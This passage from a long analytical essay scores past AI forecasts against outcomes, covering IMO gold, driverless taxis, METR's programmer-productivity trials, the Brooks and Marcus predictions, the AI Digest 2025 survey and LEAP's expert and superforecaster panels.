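| Manifold, after the early trade | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
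| XPT experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Manifold | Shortly before July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Manifold has the best scores, but neither of its prices is a fair comparison with the XPT panel. Its 2025 traders had almost three more years of information than the panel, and its early 2022 price came from a market that had barely started.

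Yudkowsky made his forecast at least six months before the XPT began, without knowing about Minerva, so later information cannot explain why he scored better. He gave gold almost twice the probability that the experts did and seven times the superforecasters', though he still put it below 50%. Selection might explain his better score, because he and Christiano had looked for topics on which they disagreed, and people have kept citing this exchange partly because its result was so clear. His forecast is evidence that some enthusiasts took rapid progress in mathematics more seriously than the panel did, but one event cannot show that they were better forecasters.

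The result was also close. Both models solved five of the six problems perfectly, at seven points each, and so scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold in 2025. If each had lost one point, AI would have missed gold at the contest, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would probably have had the best score in the table. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder.

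## Driverless cars, programmer productivity and the public sceptics

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but many people expected too much of driverless cars and of the AI programming tools of early 2025. Well-known sceptics foresaw some of these disappointments, but several of their forecasts have failed too.

### Promises about driverless cars

In the mid-2010s, company leaders announced driverless cars with dates attached.

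| Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars in a commercial ride service in 2021 | No such service; Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides in 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
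| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), with 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. These failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Brooks chose the list and every forecast on it assumed that the same technical problem was nearly solved. If the correlation between any two forecasts were 0.5, the 18 would be worth about two independent ones as evidence.

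AI researchers were more cautious. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming human truck drivers by about 2027, which has yet to arrive. Some enthusiasts backed the optimistic view with money. According to Brooks, many Tesla buyers paid for software that would supposedly let their cars work as driverless taxis when the owners weren't using them. In 2024 Tesla announced that its taxi service would use specially built cars instead.

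Driverless taxis have since arrived on a smaller scale. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If it succeeds, it will be about five years late in reaching the fleet size it announced in 2018.

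Another Waymo forecast, of 1 million weekly trips in 2026, is about to come due. When Claims Journal reported it in February, in *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), the company provided about 400,000 paid rides a week. On 17 November a spokesperson said the number was "over half a million". Waymo had already announced 500,000 in March, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, so "over half a million" may include some growth since then. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, and that nearly half of the miles its cars now drive there are without a passenger. Nothing public suggests that Waymo's total is close to a million.

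Brooks argues that even these taxis fall short of the original promise. In 2017 a "self-driving" car meant one that never needed human help. Remote staff advise Waymo's cars in situations the cars cannot handle. Brooks says people believe this happens every few miles, but the companies do not publish a figure. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help at dark traffic lights that the staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

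The remote staff give the car instructions but do not steer it, and passengers who only care whether the driver's seat is empty would call the service driverless. Some of the old forecasts came true several years late by that looser standard, but are still unfulfilled by Brooks's.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI helps experienced programmers work faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which included 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

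Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

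METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction of the result. The table shows what each forecast would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Forecaster | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 37 minutes | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes | 57 |
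| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes | 43 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes | 39 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes | – |

AI made the developers slower, and they did not notice. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so even its favourable end was worse than all the forecasts. The developers misjudged the effect of AI but predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times for tasks with AI.

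The experts' forecasts were reasonable given earlier research. Two previous experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%, and the experts predicted almost exactly the average. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. METR's developers worked on projects they knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI's unreliability. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

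The trial also provides only one forecasting question, so the error shared by all 88 experts counts as one miss. Machine learning expertise did not help on this question, since the economists were about as accurate.

### Newer coding tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

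The true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

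People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The estimates for speed may be higher because people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that were hardly worth doing before. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual.

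Another METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had people do the same research task with one of two Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment does not measure AI's total benefit. But it suggests that a trial of early-2025 tools is weak evidence about programmers today.

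Evidence from inside an AI company points to the same conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

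The forecasts for the 2025 trial were about the tools of that time, so these later gains do not make them correct. But anyone who took the trial as proof that AI would not speed up programmers was probably wrong within a year.

### Dated claims by famous people

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed, because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

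That test measures employment, but Hinton's deadline was about AI's ability. He has since said that he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, because they do much more than read images and the United States now has too few of them.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% claim as missed, but Amodei later said that it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers.

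The disagreement is about what "the code" covers. If it means all the world's software, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. METR estimated that Anthropic's coding tool accounted for about 4% of code updates on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in early 2026. Including other AI tools would raise the share, but probably not to anywhere near 90%.

A high share of AI-written code would not necessarily mean much more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that output did not keep pace because people took longer to review the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

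AI Forecast Ledger also records misses for Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". "May" could mean a probability of 20% or 80%, so marking Altman's statement simply as right or wrong is too crude.

The same problem affects the only success among the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, but he had given this a probability of at least 16% and never said it was likely.

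The site selects what it calls "the loudest" predictions, so four misses out of five is not a fair estimate of how often prominent people are wrong. A complete list of forecasts gives a better estimate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The report grades itself, but it publishes every verdict. It found that its misses were more about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early. Benjamin Todd has compared company leaders with other groups of forecasters, which isn't possible with a list of famous quotations.

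### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates attached about driverless cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows some of them.

| Event | Date given in 2018 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models in 2023, by his own grading |
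| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo by 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities in September 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Laboratory robot carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2025 | No demonstration by January 2026 |

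Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who wrote "not before 2040" beside every item would have a perfect record until one of them happened before then, so long delays are weak evidence of Brooks's skill.

He does not take advantage of this in his own grading. He calls himself far too optimistic about electric cars, although sales are almost certain to stay below 30% before 2027, as he predicted. He evidently treats his dates as rough estimates of when things will happen. By that standard, his worst error on driverless taxis was expecting them too late, while the executives expected them too early. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like the one he described, "8 years earlier than I predicted", but objects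 that it still relies on remote staff. He consistently applies the same strict definition to the executives, but it improves his record and worsens theirs.

His forecast about the next big thing also counts as correct only on a generous reading. Language models became the centre of attention in 2023, and Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the new technology would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, so they hardly count as something beyond it.

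In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported. No such slump came in 2024 or 2025. Brooks hedged his warning with "may", so it should be treated with the same caution as Altman's claim about agents.

Brooks has done best on robots, his speciality. He doubted that they would soon handle objects with human-like hands or move around cluttered homes, and as of January 2026 they still could not. His newer forecasts are harder to check. In one, he predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but he does not say how to measure this.

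### Gary Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came three months later, and GPT-4 followed within a year. Marcus gave no date or test, so nobody can score his claim, but AI progress clearly did not stop.

His forecasts for 2024 were more specific. He expected seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, price wars between companies and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. These forecasts were roughly right. His forecast that there would be no massive advance is more doubtful, because in September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

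Marcus has also tried to get optimists to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Musk did not accept. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a smaller bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. They group the tasks by the level of human ability required:

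- **Ordinary adults:** understand a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- **The most capable people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

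Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even at those odds. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Brundage expressed confidence by agreeing to these odds, but the bet doesn't give him much reason to be accurate. Marcus could accept the same odds even if he thought he would probably lose, so we can infer little about his forecast from them.

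In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. If Marcus wins, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.03, while a 91% forecast for Brundage would score 0.83. If Brundage wins, the Metaculus forecast will score 0.69 and the 91% forecast would score 0.01.

The bet is still open. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task even if no company has attempted it, unlike in Metaculus's question about weakly general AI. After a mathematician objected that the proof task was vague, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on results already in computer-checked libraries, and AI must convert all 20.

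Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Three of them require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human involvement. Even if AI manages the other seven, Brundage needs at least one of these three to win, so the outcome could depend on the judges' taste.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Marcus most clearly misjudged what AI would be able to do at its best. In September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). An unreleased Anthropic model proved it in November 2026. Marcus's complaint implied that the goal was far-fetched, but he gave no date or probability. Häggström adds that the proof surprised most people, so this error does not set Marcus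 apart from less sceptical forecasters. Brooks, who warned of an AI winter, also underestimated how much more AI could do.

Marcus and Brooks both did better on reliability and deployment. Marcus was right that hallucinations would persist, and Brooks was right that executives had underestimated the work between a good demonstration and a large driverless service. A system can fail many times before it finds a correct proof and still succeed, because a computer can check the proof, but a driverless taxi or an AI legal assistant has to work nearly every time, and its mistakes may be harder to spot.

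Reliability remains a problem even for the newest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

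## One-year-ahead forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Public figures rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts, and some, like Brooks, look decades ahead. Numerical forecasts for a year ahead are much easier to score. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, collected such forecasts from its readers at the end of 2024. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have since made similar forecasts for the end of 2026.

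### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest (2025) ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most came through X and the newsletter, so they belong to the enthusiast community. However, according to Epoch AI, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. AI Digest's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, so it is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

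Respondents forecast the best AI score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and public concern about technology. They could also add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
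|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in Python code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
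| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Epoch AI originally reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and the 86% in the last column may refer to that figure.

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40. Of the five forecasts, two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. By comparison, the first MATH forecast in Steinhardt's contest was off by nearly 38 points.

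The intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly the ideal rate. By contrast, Dillon and Mühlbacher had both found Metaculus forecasters much too sure of their numbers. But only about a third of the AI Digest respondents gave intervals, and the 81% is based on only five separate results, because everyone's intervals for a benchmark were scored against the same result.

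### How o3 affected the forecasts

The overall median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was close to the result partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were slightly too high. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives rankings for 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 had already beaten it. The later group's median was about 10% too high.

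The o3 score that OpenAI announced came from its own tests. o3 scored only 18.7% at best when Epoch AI tested it, and the final 40.7% also came from Epoch AI's tests. People who made forecasts after the announcement therefore started from a figure that was probably too high, and their forecasts were also slightly too high.

The same thing may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3. Some respondents treated this as the current record. AI Digest later said the score did not qualify because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and put the qualifying record for December at 62%. Other respondents expected fast progress because AI companies put so much effort into this benchmark. The median forecast was 88%, which was also slightly higher than the share of problems that at least one of the many models tested by Epoch AI had solved (87%).

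The starting value for Cybench was too low. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with an older OpenAI model. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

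OSWorld's developers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes results hard to compare over time. The 13-point error is therefore little evidence of how skilled the forecasters were.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The largest error was on AI Digest's question about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true value at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

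The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the corrected starting value of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting value explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8 times. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, as they thought it had before.

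Epoch AI considers this the most striking result of the survey, because the respondents were among the people most optimistic about near-term AI progress and still expected far too little revenue. They overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. Some had thought that job losses and safety concerns would suddenly increase public attention.

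AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median was 30%. Epoch AI counts this increase as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the original threshold. But AI Digest had said in mid-2025 that nobody could settle the question, since OpenAI had replaced its rating system.

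The median forecasts look good only if the weapons question is excluded. Their Brier score is 0.14 without it and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. On a scale from about −6 to 2, where higher is better, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

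The benchmark results don't favour the median respondent's HLMI date of 2030 over a later year, because respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts about AI, notes that a naive reading would suggest AI is on track for 2030, since the benchmark forecasts were about right. Forecasters who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much can be inferred from them about how far off human-level AI is. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

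Several of the AI Futures Project's staff did well. Of those who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. Staff who did badly had less reason to share their names, so these ranks may overstate how well the staff did as a group. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

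Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third. She answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and later graded her own answers. She expected slightly too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too much public concern. She forecast about $17 billion in revenue, far below the result. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

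Even forecasters who try to explain their errors honestly can get the explanation wrong at first. Cotra, who is unusually open about her errors, first blamed her revenue error on misreading the question, since the companies' total revenue for 2025 was close to $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied AI Digest's starting value by a growth rate, which would have given the same answer however she read the question.

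### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP surveys about 1,400 members of the public in addition to its experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a new set of questions, called a wave, each month and plans to continue until 2028. In the first three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The standard deviation for the whole panel is therefore about 1.4 times (√2) that of a typical expert, so a single expert's range will be too narrow even if the expert reports their uncertainty honestly.

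In April and May 2026, participants forecast AI's 80% time horizon, as METR measures it. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks, and tests AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a human needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × 4^(−1/k), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful for deciding what work to give AI without checking the results.

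The record was 1.5 hours when the wave began on 20 April. These are the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's results.

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

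The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to the long-run trend. Their error came mainly from the starting value of 1.5 hours, which was already out of date because Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but METR had not yet published a measurement. Outdated starting values had caused similar errors in the AI Digest survey.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI models are quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP participant, thought in October that his forecast of 6 hours for the end of the year was on track. If he is right, the experts' median was too low by a factor of about 1.8, or roughly six months of progress at the rate they expected.

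An accurate forecast of METR's figure might still reveal little about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

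### Other LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP's participants also forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

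This error amounts to only about three problems, because the section contained just 15. A score of 14% means solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how pessimistic they were. One reader of the report noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. So AI models had already solved 20% of the problems between them, and GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two problems.

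Experts' error on FrontierMath is clearer. In LEAP's first waves, in 2025, only 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark (come close to the highest achievable score) by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

LEAP's forecasts about the use of AI were also too low. According to Todd, most participants thought people would use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

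All of these errors are underestimates, partly because nobody can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too high until the year is over. The question about work tasks avoids this problem because its date has passed. The AI Digest survey also avoids it, and its benchmark errors went in both directions.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's first report presented 23% as the probability experts assigned to rapid AI progress by 2030, but LEAP had asked them to forecast how its panel would vote. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

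Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and another user, titotal, explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Three different questions were involved:

- How likely is rapid progress? (Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as if they had asked this.)
- How likely is it that "rapid progress" will be the panel's most common choice? (A footnote described the question this way.)
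- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid progress"? (LEAP asked this.)

A simplified example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it if progress is slower. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of the panel is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

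Under the same assumptions, an expert who expected a share of 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible shares. With absolute error, the expert in the example would do best to answer 20%, the share in the more likely case.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. If most respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was accidentally close to the truth, but nobody can tell from the answers how many did.

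The institute corrected the wording in its report. It defended asking about the panel by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the report's main findings each relied on several pieces of evidence and did not depend on this question. Both points are reasonable, but 23% is still not an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Titotal suggested asking directly for that probability as well as for a forecast of the panel's votes.

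Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slowest includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. At the time, the Metaculus community did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. An ambitious slow scenario might lead people to expect more progress. It also leaves those who expect less with no option that matches their view.

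The company Good Judgment later objected to the institute's summary of another set of LEAP answers, about when AI would forecast as well as superforecasters. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one participant points out that beating the median superforecaster on a benchmark is much harder than being competitive.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

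In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, with rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He judges that about three of these figures are on track and three or four were too low. In August 2025 he made formal forecasts as a LEAP participant. Of the five he has checked, he expects three to fall within his stated ranges, and AI has already far exceeded the other two.

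He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He puts AI's score at the end of 2025 at 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts it at 33%. His forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most of LEAP's.

In the winter of 2024–25, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had at least six more months of information and was more optimistic than most of LEAP, yet he expected a lower score even a year after that date. The enthusiasts were clearly more accurate here than the professional panel. This is only one benchmark, though, and o3's jump to 24% had influenced most of the AI Digest respondents just before they answered.

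Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he chose forecasts about halfway between it and the old one. This was a reasonable hedge and would have worked well if progress had slowed again. Second, he misjudged how scores grow. Steady progress tends to multiply scores while they are low, so an AI that has gone from 2% to 4% might go from 10% to 20% in the same time, but Todd's intuition was closer to 12%.

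His ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. He did not give every group the same questions or calculate a common score such as the Brier score. For the experts, superforecasters and public, he mostly used questions that he had answered himself, several of which do not resolve until the end of 2026. Most of the results also come from the same period of fast progress, which favours any group that tends to expect more progress than the others.

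The relative accuracy of the experts and superforecasters is especially uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups give similar forecasts on most questions. On METR's time horizon, the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts, so they were slightly closer to the result.

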